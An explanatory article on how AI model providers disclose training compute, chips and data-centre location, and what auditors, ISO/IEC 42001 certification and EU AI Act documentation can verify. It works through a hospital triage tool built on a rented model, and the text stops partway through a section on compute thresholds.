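# Disclosure of compute, hardware and location by AI model providers, and what third-party assurance can conclude with and without it

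## What compute, hardware and location mean, and why an auditor asks

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models train and run them on specialised chips, often many thousands at a time, in data centres that few outsiders enter. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, hardware is the type and number of chips, and location is where the chips run. Companies publish some of this information, give some to regulators or business customers, and keep the rest confidential.

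Compute, hardware and location matter to auditors, who check whether a company's statements about its AI system are true. An auditor can reach some conclusions without knowing anything about the data centre, for example by testing from a laptop whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. But an auditor cannot use such a test to find out whether the developer has secretly trained a second, more capable model.

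A model usually reaches its users through several organisations. The provider develops the model and supplies it to others. A deployer uses the model in its own work or product, but often does not run it. Instead, the deployer's software sends requests to an endpoint, a network address where a host company offers the model to customers.

### Training, inference and the three facts

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training, chips process huge amounts of text and adjust the parameters a little at a time. During inference, when the trained model is run, chips combine a request with the parameters to produce an output. Compute, hardware and location can each differ a good deal between training and inference. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), developers concentrate training in very large clusters of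 connected chips but can spread inference over smaller sites in many places. A provider could train a model in one country and answer customers' requests on different chips in five others.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on a chip, such as one multiplication. Large training runs now exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the examples below all involve Nvidia GPUs. The type of chip affects cost and speed, and can also affect what the model produces. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and Erben and colleagues put the gain from moving from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format at about twofold. Hosts therefore have a reason to quantise models, which means storing their parameters at lower precision. This makes the models cheaper to run and can change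 their outputs.

Location can mean a building, a country or a cloud region, which is the area a cloud company names when it sells computing capacity. How precise it needs to be depends on why someone is asking. A lawyer may need to know only the country, while someone who inspects locks and visitor logs needs the address.

### Estimating training compute

Nobody counts the operations in a training run one by one. The standard estimate starts from the chips:

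C = N × H × U × L

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak number of operations per second that one chip can perform, U the average utilisation and L the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips achieve. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time idle while data moves through memory or across the network. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for utilisation, a usual length of two to four months for a leading training run, and a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) includes a narrower utilisation range of 38% to 43% for one large model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on clusters of H100s.

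The European Commission (2025) worked through the formula in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. One example is a small language model whose documentation reports 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. GPU-hours already combine the number of chips with the time, so the calculation is 370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 50% utilisation, which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

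The 50% utilisation figure is an assumption. At 40%, close to Meta's figure, the same GPU-hours yield about 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The range in Erben and colleagues gives between 2.6 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of three when a provider discloses its chips and hours but not its utilisation.

Training compute can also be estimated from the model itself. For many language models, it is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is the sum of two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Erben and colleagues applied this formula to the largest Llama 3.1 model and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within about 6% of a more detailed calculation.

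With both routes available, an auditor can check one estimate against the other. Meta used 16,384 H100s for that model. At 40% utilisation they perform about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and would need some 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a plausible length for such a run. If the answer had been two weeks or two years, one of the inputs would have been wrong. The comparison is coarse because honest estimates by the two routes can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would therefore treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider had broken the reporting rules, so a provider that understated its figure by a third would probably pass.

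A compute total also depends on what the provider counts. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% and expects providers to document their assumptions. Two careful people could therefore report different totals for the same model, and an auditor who receives a total without the method has little to check.

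### Claim, criteria, evidence, conclusion

In third-party assurance, such as an audit, an independent body checks claims about an AI system or organisation and states a conclusion. The practice is much older than AI. Accountants have an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). Under that standard, an auditor measures a claim against criteria, gathers enough evidence of appropriate quality, and issues a written conclusion.

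An auditor might examine a provider's claim that it trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The criteria could be the Commission's counting rules, including the 30% margin. The evidence might be cluster usage logs, cloud invoices and the provider's own calculation. The conclusion would be about whether the figure contains a material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to matter to the people who rely on it.

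The strength of an auditor's conclusion depends on how much work the auditor does. Reasonable assurance, the higher grade, requires enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and the auditor gives a positive opinion that the figure is accurate. Limited assurance involves less work and accepts more risk, so the auditor concludes only that nothing they saw gave reason to think the figure materially wrong. If the evidence supports neither grade, the auditor may be able to issue a qualified conclusion. If a qualified conclusion would not serve the report's readers, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier AI companies.

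A provider discloses a fact by stating it to someone. An auditor verifies it by confirming, from evidence, that the statement is true; Brundage and colleagues use a training compute figure as their example of something to verify. Many disclosed figures have never been verified, and an auditor can verify a figure that the public never sees. Evidence is more valuable when it comes from a party other than the provider. Cloud companies already hold billing and performance data on their customers' training runs, though Erben and colleagues caution that such data are less valuable when the provider and the cloud company are closely tied or are the same firm. Another source of such evidence is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about what the chip is and what software it is running.

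### Four checks on a hospital's triage tool

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that reads nurses' intake notes in the emergency department and sorts patients by urgency. The vendor built it on a large provider's language model, and a cloud company runs the model. The hospital and the vendor are both deployers, and neither has seen the chips involved. The vendor gives the hospital a favourable audit report from the previous spring.

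The auditor first needs to establish that the system it tested is the one now in the emergency department, because otherwise the rest of the report is worth little. The cloud company may since have moved the model to cheaper chips and quantised it, so that a borderline patient who would have been "urgent" in spring is "standard" in autumn. A record of the chips and number formats in use at both times would reveal that change, but it would not reveal every change. Brundage and colleagues describe how new instructions, filters or rules for routing requests can alter a system's behaviour while the underlying model stays the same, which they call configuration drift. The auditor could instead rerun the original tests on the live endpoint every month. That requires no disclosure about hardware, but it detects only changes that affect the results of those tests.

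The hospital also needs to know whether the auditor saw everything relevant. For example, the vendor might send overnight requests to a smaller, cheaper model that the report omits. The auditor should be able to check this in the vendor's request logs. Omissions further up the supply chain are harder to find. If the provider claims that the auditor has examined all its powerful models, the auditor must rule out undisclosed models, which testing the known ones cannot do. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

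One response is compute accounting, the systematic tracking of computing power to verify how a company used it and whether large runs went undisclosed. An auditor who knows how many chips the provider controls, and for how long, can compare that capacity with the runs and services the provider has declared, and ask about the remainder. Erben and colleagues treat the search for undeclared runs as a separate problem from checking declared ones. An auditor can test a declared figure, but to find an undeclared run, someone must first find out who has access to large clusters, through cloud companies' customer records, chip sales or even satellite images. Brundage and colleagues concede that compute accounting is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds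 on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if the model, or the system around it, has also been audited. The hospital's vendor cannot supply an audit of the model it builds on or of the system around it.

Location affects jurisdiction and security. The nurse's notes are medical records, and the country where inference takes place may affect which law protects them and which authority could demand a copy. The place of training matters much less for the notes, unless the provider also trains on them. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so a European authority that wanted a cloud company's records would often need help from another government. Brundage and colleagues count physical or digital access to the chips as a possible weakness in the protection of a provider's training systems and stored models. Someone who gets into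 the building might copy the model or tamper with it, even if the provider defends its public endpoint well.

Finally, the vendor's brochure advertises low energy use, low carbon emissions and a low cost per patient. An auditor cannot test these claims from the tool's outputs. Energy use depends on the chips and how long they run, and emissions also depend on how the local grid generates electricity, so location matters here too. The auditor would have to ask whether the claims cover inference alone or include a share of the energy used for training. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also work back from energy consumption to hours of chip use, and so test a provider's compute figure.

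### Who receives the information

None of these checks requires the provider to publish everything. Anyone can read what a provider puts on its website, including competitors and thieves. A customer such as the hospital may learn more under its contract, perhaps the cloud region that handles its requests. An auditor bound by confidentiality can see much more, including usage logs and compute records. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements such as having auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. A regulator can demand information by law, usually with a duty to protect it. The Commission, for example, has committed to keeping trade secrets and other business information confidential when it supervises providers.

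Companies have reasons to prefer the narrower channels. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists commercial confidentiality and the fear that sharing too much will weaken security among the reasons firms withhold information from their own auditors. For example, a data centre's address is useful to inspectors but also to intruders. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay private. They propose that a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full audit report while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version.

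A provider that publishes no compute figure may still have shown one to an auditor or a regulator. The hospital cannot tell from the provider's website and has to look in the audit report. The accountants' standard requires the report to describe the basis for the auditor's conclusion, such as whether the auditor examined the cluster's logs or accepted a letter from the provider.

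## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying an organisation that rents its model

If the hospital's vendor provides a certificate instead of an audit report, the certificate is probably for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation runs part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO's earlier management system standards for quality and information security.

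The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products and services that include AI. A ten-person company that rents a model can therefore seek certification, as can the company that trained it. Organisations don't have to adopt the standard. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the text unchanged as a European standard, and gave national standards bodies in 34 countries until September to do the same.

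### The record of computing resources

Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard contain general requirements, such as assessing risks, running internal audits and correcting faults. Annex A lists specific controls, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Control A.4.5, as reproduced by the British consultancy AvISO, requires an organisation to document information about the system and computing resources it uses for its AI system.

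The control leaves the content of the record largely open. The guidance in B.4.5 suggests that it could cover:

- what the system needs in order to run, for example whether it has to work on a device with little memory;
- where the resources are, for example on the organisation's premises, in the cloud or at the edge (on equipment close to the user, such as a tablet on a ward);
- the processing resources, including network and storage;
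- the impact of the hardware, including its cost and the environmental effects of making and using it.

The guidance also notes that development, deployment and operation can need different resources. If the triage vendor adapted its model on rented GPUs in January and now only sends requests to an endpoint, it should record both arrangements.

This list does not include FLOP. A provider could satisfy the control by recording the chips and site of its training cluster, without adding up the compute used in a run. An auditor testing a claimed training total would find some of the inputs in that record, but would still need the length of the run and the utilisation. The certification auditor sees the record, but the control does not require the organisation to publish it, so customers see it only if the organisation chooses to share it.

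A broader control, A.4.2, makes the reason for keeping the record clearer. It requires an organisation to identify and document the resources it needs at each stage of an AI system's life. AvISO lists the resources in the guidance as system components, data, tools (including models), computing and people. The guidance suggests data flow diagrams as one way to document them, and links the documentation to the AI system impact assessment, in which the organisation works out how its system could affect individuals, groups and society.

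For the triage tool, the vendor might draw a diagram that starts at the nurse's keyboard and ends at the endpoint. If the endpoint is in the United States, the impact assessment should cover whether American authorities could demand patients' notes. If part of the system runs on a tablet in the ward, the assessment should cover theft of the tablet. The diagram should also include the network, because nurses will have to sort patients by hand if the connection fails. A vendor that leaves out the endpoint may miss the risks that depend on it.

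### From scope to certificate

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, such as BSI, DNV or Bureau Veritas, because ISO does not issue certificates. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certification body's work.

Bodies that certify management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which prohibits them from consulting on any management system they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The most important is that they must use people who understand AI systems and their risks as well as auditing, so an auditor with experience only in factory quality would not be enough. They must also allow enough audit time for what the organisation does with AI.

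The triage vendor first defines the scope of its management system, including its own role as the model provider's customer and the hospital's supplier. It has duties in both roles. A scope of "the triage service supplied to hospitals" would bring the rented model into the audit. A scope of "software development at the Leeds office" might leave out the live service, and the auditor should question that scope if the vendor intends to show the certificate to hospitals.

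The vendor then assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and checks Annex A for any it has missed. It records the result in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding each control. The auditor should not let a vendor exclude A.4.5 on the ground that it owns no servers. The control covers the resources an organisation uses, and the guidance to A.4.2 expressly allows for resources that third parties supply.

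In stage 1 of the audit, the auditor reads the documents and decides whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the vendor does what the documents describe. For A.4.5, the auditor could pick a request from last week's logs, trace it through the model identifier, endpoint address, region setting in the code and cloud invoice, and compare each with the resource record. Interviews also matter, because the resource record is unlikely to stay accurate for long if the engineer who changes the endpoint has never heard of it.

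A nonconformity, or failure to meet a requirement, is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. An outdated model name in one entry would usually be minor. Having no record for the live service could be major, and so could outdated model names in the records for every product, because they would suggest that nobody maintains the records. The vendor has to correct the fault, find its cause and address it. The certification body must verify that major nonconformities have been corrected before it grants the certificate, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones.

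Someone who did not carry out the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate confirms that, within the stated scope, the organisation runs a management system that meets the standard, but not that the model is accurate or safe. The auditor may check, without repeating the tests, that the vendor tests for patients whom the tool ranks too low and that someone acts on the results. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to stop their clients from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has been certified.

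The certificate also does not cover the vendor's suppliers. The model provider may hold its own certificate, but if that covers only its commercial service, the provider could run a research cluster outside the scope. A certificate of this kind cannot settle the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues raise, because the auditor checks the systems within the scope and does not search for others.

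The hospital also cannot tell from the certificate whether the vendor treated A.4.5 as applicable or what the vendor wrote in the record. To find out, the hospital needs the statement of applicability and the relevant entries, which the vendor may be willing to show under a confidentiality agreement.

### What a deployer can record for itself

The vendor reaches its model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. It can inspect and document its own servers and its side of the connection to the rented model, but it has to rely on others for information about the other side.

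| Fact | What the deployer can record | What only the provider or host knows | Evidence that can stand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model identifier, endpoint and dates of use | Number format, and any changes behind the endpoint | Change notices, repeated tests |
| Location of inference | Region setting, and any region reported with the response | The site that handled each request | Contract terms, SOC 2 report |
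| Location of storage | Storage setting, and its own copies | Where the provider keeps logs and backups | Data processing agreement, subprocessor list |
| Chips | Usually nothing | Type and number | Written answer from the host |
| Processing resources | Requests, tokens and response times | Chip-hours | Invoices |
| Environmental impact | Energy used by its own equipment | Energy per request, and the local grid | The provider's published averages, if any |

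A deployer that asks its host about the chips, records that the host declined to answer and monitors the outputs has a reasonable case that it has met A.4.5, since it has nothing else to document. The same model may still behave differently on different hosts. EU law entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model to some technical documentation from its provider.

Region settings are the best evidence the deployer controls. Developers who call Anthropic's Claude models directly can set where inference runs for each request, and Anthropic's developer documentation page *Data residency* lists two values. The default, "global", allows inference in any available geography, while "us" keeps it on infrastructure in the United States and adds 10% to the token price. European customers cannot restrict inference to Europe on this route. Anthropic supports the setting on Claude 4.6 and later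 models, and requests that include it for older models return an error.

Customers can give a workspace, which is a section of their account, a list of allowed inference regions, and the API returns an error if a request specifies any other region. If the vendor claims to use only American inference, the auditor can test this by asking an engineer to send a "global" request and checking that it fails. A default region is weaker evidence, because developers can override it in individual requests.

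Each response also includes a field for where inference ran, which the vendor can log and an auditor can total over a year. This is better evidence than a setting alone because it covers individual requests, but the field is Anthropic's own report, and the auditor has no independent view of the data centre.

Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* distinguishes data residency, which is where the company stores prompts and outputs, from inference residency, which is where the model processes them. The United States is the only storage region Anthropic offers for its own API. The storage region also determines where Anthropic does some other work, such as converting images and executing code. For Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations, Anthropic cautions that a US-only inference setting does not affect connected services such as Slack or Google Drive, which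 process data on their own infrastructure.

A deployer can also use Claude through a cloud company, where the region options differ. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer can keep inference in one region, let AWS route requests within a geography such as the EU, or let it route them worldwide. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends single-region inference for strict compliance with a one-region rule, and routing within a geography for laws that apply to a wider area. An auditor can find the choice in the vendor's code, because the model identifiers for the routed versions begin with a prefix such as "us." or "global."

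An AWS log that contains only the source region, where the customer makes the call, does not establish where inference took place, because AWS may process the call in a different destination region. For example, a request that a developer sends to AWS in Northern Virginia under an American routing profile can run in Ohio.

Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, had no European option for Claude in July 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). Customers could choose only global processing or an American data zone. Even when Microsoft hosted the model, automatic safeguards could flag content for review by Anthropic's staff, so some customer data could leave Microsoft's cloud. InfoQ also quoted an anonymous Reddit user who wrote that a client, a large Dutch bank, had prohibited Claude on Foundry for this reason. The post is weak evidence about the bank, but the concern follows directly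 from the lack of a European zone.

The auditor can also use a supplier's subprocessor list to check whether the vendor's data flow diagram omits a company. A subprocessor is a company that handles personal data for a supplier that is itself handling it for a customer. Microsoft, for example, publishes a list of the subprocessors it has authorised and lets customers subscribe to changes. Such a list shows which companies may receive data, but not which one handled a particular request.

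A SOC 2 report contains more evidence about how a supplier operates. An independent accountant examines the supplier's controls against criteria for security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year.

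The auditor has to read a SOC 2 report closely before using it to support a claim about location. The provider writes the description of its own system, and may name its cloud host without naming the regions. It may also leave the host's controls out of the examination, which accountants call the carve-out method. In that case, the vendor needs the host's report as well, or it has no independent evidence about physical security at the data centre. The report may also depend on controls at the vendor's end, such as choosing the right region setting, and only the vendor can show that it operated those.

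When no technical evidence exists, the vendor's last resort is its contract with the host. A clause that commits the host to a named region lets the vendor hold the host responsible, and a clause requiring notice of changes lets the vendor know when to update the record. An auditor can confirm that the commitment exists, but needs other evidence to conclude that the host kept it.

### Testing "cloud, region unknown"

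A vendor's resource record that reads "cloud, region unknown" satisfies A.4.5 on a literal reading. The guidance lists location among the information that the record "can include", and its examples of location (on-premises, cloud and edge) are types of computing environment, not places. An auditor who raised a nonconformity only because the record lacked a country would struggle to identify the requirement the vendor had broken.

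Although Annex B is labelled normative, a term standards bodies use for text that forms part of the requirements, its guidance is worded permissively. The standard also does not ask organisations to justify in the statement of applicability which parts of the guidance they follow. A stronger objection than the normative label is that the vendor cannot properly assess the hardware's environmental impact, which the guidance also lists, without knowing which grid supplies the electricity. For a small deployer, though, uncertainty about energy per request may matter more than uncertainty about the grid.

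The entry becomes a problem when another part of the management system depends on the missing fact. An online shop that uses a model to write descriptions of its own furniture could justify "region unknown" in one line, since the text contains no personal data and will soon be public. The triage vendor, however, sends medical notes to the model, so its impact assessment has to consider which country's law applies to them. The vendor cannot do this if the record leaves the country blank. The auditor could then accept the record under A.4.5 and still have grounds for a nonconformity against the impact assessment, and perhaps against the vendor's management of suppliers.

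The reason the region is unknown also matters. If nobody at the vendor asked, the auditor has found a weakness in the process. If the vendor uses Anthropic's API with global routing, there is no single region to record. The accurate entry would be "cloud, global routing, region varies by request", with the reported region in the logs and a note of who accepted the risk. The vendor could pay a 10% surcharge to replace that entry with "United States", but this might not be an improvement for a European hospital.

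An auditor can certify the organisation without knowing the region where the model runs, but cannot then support a claim that patient data stay in Europe. If the vendor has made that claim to the hospital, "region unknown" is evidence that the claim had no basis.

### Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Some deployers are a further step away from the model. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Excel and other Microsoft products, can use Claude as well as other models. Microsoft passes their requests to Claude, so they depend on Microsoft's settings, documentation and contract for the location of inference.

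For many European customers, the important contract term is the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data in Microsoft 365 and its other online services within the EU or the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA): Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Microsoft distinguishes AI companies that act as its subprocessors, under Microsoft's data protection terms, from independent processors, which handle data under their own terms. Which contract applies to Claude does not by itself determine whether Claude falls inside the boundary.

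Microsoft added Claude to Copilot in September 2025 as an independent service. *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that Microsoft told customers that neither its customer agreements nor its commitments on data residency, audit and compliance applied to their use of Anthropic's services. *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) had already questioned how many of the controls in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, could work on data that a third party processes. An auditor that autumn could not have relied on Microsoft's contract for the part of Copilot that ran on Claude.

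Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor in January 2026. Microsoft then applied its Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum to Claude in Copilot, but kept Claude outside the EU Data Boundary and switched it off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. In June, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) still warned customers that their data left Microsoft's cloud for Anthropic's data centres, mainly in the United States.

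Microsoft soon introduced an exception to "off by default", a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer. According to Microsoft, the setting was on by default for customer accounts created in the EU, EFTA and the UK after 25 March 2026, and processing took place outside the EU Data Boundary. A new European customer's data could therefore have crossed the boundary without anyone in the organisation choosing this, and an auditor who checked only the main Anthropic setting would have missed it.

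Microsoft then announced that the location would change as well. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, promised on 5 November that customers in the EU and EFTA would be able to use Claude in Copilot with processing inside the boundary by the end of 2026. He said processing would move automatically for customers who already used Claude. He did not mention the UK, so a British hospital cannot assume that the commitment covers it.

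Lamanna also described Claude as off by default in the EU and EFTA. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) says Microsoft will switch Claude on for customers there who have never made a choice on 9 December 2026. On the same day, Microsoft will retire the option to allow Claude only in the Microsoft 365 apps. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) warns that customers on that option will move to "All users" unless an administrator picks another setting first.

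As of late November, the move had been announced and was due to start in December. A customer could find Claude switched on before its processing had moved, because 9 December falls before the end-of-year deadline in Lamanna's announcement. An auditor who visits in that period should ask for Microsoft's confirmation, with a date, that this customer's processing has moved. The announcement alone would not show that the data stayed in Europe.

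The plan does not cover every Claude model. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Topedia Blog, the advanced models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 require Anthropic to store data outside Microsoft's customer agreement. These models have their own setting, which is off by default. A resource record that lists only "Claude, via Copilot" is therefore too vague, because the Claude models in Copilot come with different terms.

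Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Bloomberg, November 2026) that Anthropic is introducing a system for these advanced models that lets business customers keep the required 30 days of prompts and responses in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records there for signs of attacks and alerts Anthropic, which cannot open the data. A deployer using the system could name the storage location in its own record instead of relying on Anthropic for it. Metz does not discuss whether customers who reach the models through Copilot will have the option.

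A promise to process data in Europe can also have exceptions for busy periods. In April 2026 Microsoft introduced flex routing, which lets it send Copilot inference for European customers to the United States, Canada or Australia when European data centres run short of capacity. Microsoft switched it on for existing customers on 17 April, according to TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature*; accounts created after 25 March had it on from the start. Stored data stays inside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, apart from limited pseudonymised data, but the model has to process readable text wherever it runs.

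Lamanna does not mention flex routing, so an auditor should ask Microsoft whether it will apply to Claude after the move. A customer can rule it out by selecting "Do not allow flex routing" in the administration settings. A screenshot shows the auditor that flex routing was disabled on the day of the visit. To cover the rest of the year, the auditor would need a log of changes to the setting.

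## The EU AI Act: who receives the compute figures

The hospital's vendor can ask its model provider about compute and hardware, but the EU's AI Act entitles it to only part of the answer. The Act, in force since August 2024, applies to companies that place AI models or systems on the EU market, including companies from outside the EU. Its main rules on compute concern general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the providers of these models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that other companies build on them.

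### Three lists of documentation

Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for two audiences. Annex XI lists what they must have ready for the AI Office and national authorities. Annex XII lists what they must give to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into a system. Annex IV applies to the downstream provider if its system is high-risk, a category that includes tools for triaging emergency patients. The table compares the three annexes as the EU adopted them in 2024.

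| | Annex XI | Annex XII | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Provider of the model | Provider of the model | Company that supplies the high-risk system |
| Who can see it | AI Office and national authorities | Downstream companies | National authorities |
| Compute | Computational resources used for training, and training time | Nothing | Computational resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system |
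| Hardware | No item for the training chips | How the model interacts with outside hardware, and the infrastructure needed to integrate it | Hardware on which the system is meant to run |
| Energy | Known or estimated consumption | Nothing | Nothing |
| Location | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The hardware items in the AI Act's *Annex XII* concern the use of the model, not the chips that trained it. A provider whose customers download the model might have to tell them how much memory their chips need, while a provider that offers it only through an API has much less to report.

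Annex IV covers both compute and hardware, but the company that writes this documentation may know neither for a model it rents. The triage vendor can record the chips it used to adapt and test the model, and name the model it started from. Annex IV refers to the resources used to develop "the AI system", so it is unclear whether the vendor must also account for the provider's original training run, which in practice it could not do without the provider's help.

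None of the three lists includes location, perhaps because the Act's reach does not depend on where the chips are. A provider that trains in Texas and sells in France has the same duties as one that trains in France. Data protection law and the vendor's contracts deal with the hospital's concern about which country handles its patients' notes. Providers of the most advanced models must protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model. The AI Office could ask for a data centre's address to check this, but providers do not have to include one in the documentation they prepare in advance.

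### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can use a template for the first two lists, the *Model Documentation Form* in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the EU published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The form has a column of tick boxes for each audience, and the level of detail differs by audience.

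| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months | Not included |
| Method for estimating compute | Included | Included | Not included |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | Same | Not included |
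| Compute for a sample inference task | FLOP, with the task and hardware used | Same | Not included |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Hardware needed to use the model | Not included | Not included | Included, where applicable |
| Infrastructure needed for integration | Not included | Not included | General description |

Providers should give downstream companies the part of the documentation form meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request its items, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs at the time. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. The regulator therefore does not automatically hold a completed form for every model, and a compute figure could stay in the provider's files for years. The code requires providers to keep old versions of the documentation for ten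 years after a model reaches the market.

The AI Office can use the chip-based formula to check the compute figure against the days of chip use. The form's sample entry for training time is 400,000 days on Nvidia's older A100 chips and 200,000 days on H100s. This comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, and about 8 × 10²⁴ at 30%. The Act's main compute threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between the two, so the office would also need the provider's evidence for its utilisation figure. A national authority could not make this check, because it would have only the order of magnitude of the compute and a range of months for the training time.

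A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if its cloud or hardware supplier has not given it the information it needs for an estimate, but it must then disclose what type of information is missing. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that providers may base the energy figure on computing resources when they do not know actual consumption. As of July 2026, standards bodies had not delivered the standards that would set detailed rules for documenting energy, so one provider might include cooling in its figure while another leaves it out.

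The energy field covers training only. An auditor testing the triage vendor's claim of low energy use per patient would need inference data, and the only inference data on the form is the compute for one sample task. The form also has no field for location, which the auditor would need to estimate carbon emissions.

### What the vendor's auditor can see

An auditor who asked the triage vendor for everything it has received from the provider would find a description of the model's intended uses, its general architecture and a range for its size, perhaps 100 to 500 billion parameters. The entry for required hardware would probably read "N/A", because the vendor uses an API. The documents would not include the training compute, training time or energy use.

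The auditor could not estimate the compute from this documentation either, because that also requires the number of training tokens, which the form reserves for the authorities. The range given for model size is also wide enough to change the estimate fivefold. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters" without mentioning a range, so the vendor could argue that the law entitles it to the exact number.

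The vendor can also ask the provider for more information. Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories provide additional information when a downstream company needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with its own duties under the Act. They normally have 14 days to respond, but may protect trade secrets. The vendor could ask for the training compute, arguing that Annex IV requires it to document computational resources. The provider could reply that Annex IV covers only the vendor's own work, or that the figure is confidential. The auditor should ask to see the request and the reply to check whether the vendor tried to get the figure.

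The form has no column for auditors. A private auditor hired by the vendor sees what the vendor holds, subject to the vendor's confidentiality agreement. An auditor hired by the provider can see the whole form, and also the logs behind it if the provider agrees. The vendor's auditor can therefore conclude that the vendor obtained the documentation and tested its tool properly, but not that the provider's compute figure is accurate.

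For some purposes, the vendor's auditor needs to know only the model's category. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. If the rented model is on the list, the auditor can rely on that classification without seeing the FLOP total. A model's absence from the list is weaker evidence of its category, because the provider may have failed to notify the Commission.

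Documentation may also be missing for lawful reasons. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence do not have to produce either set of documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify for that exemption they must publish the parameters, so an auditor can still count them.

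### Estimating compute for two thresholds

The European Commission's guidelines explain how it will apply the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers may estimate compute from chip use or the model's architecture, and the 30% error margin is a percentage of the figure they report.

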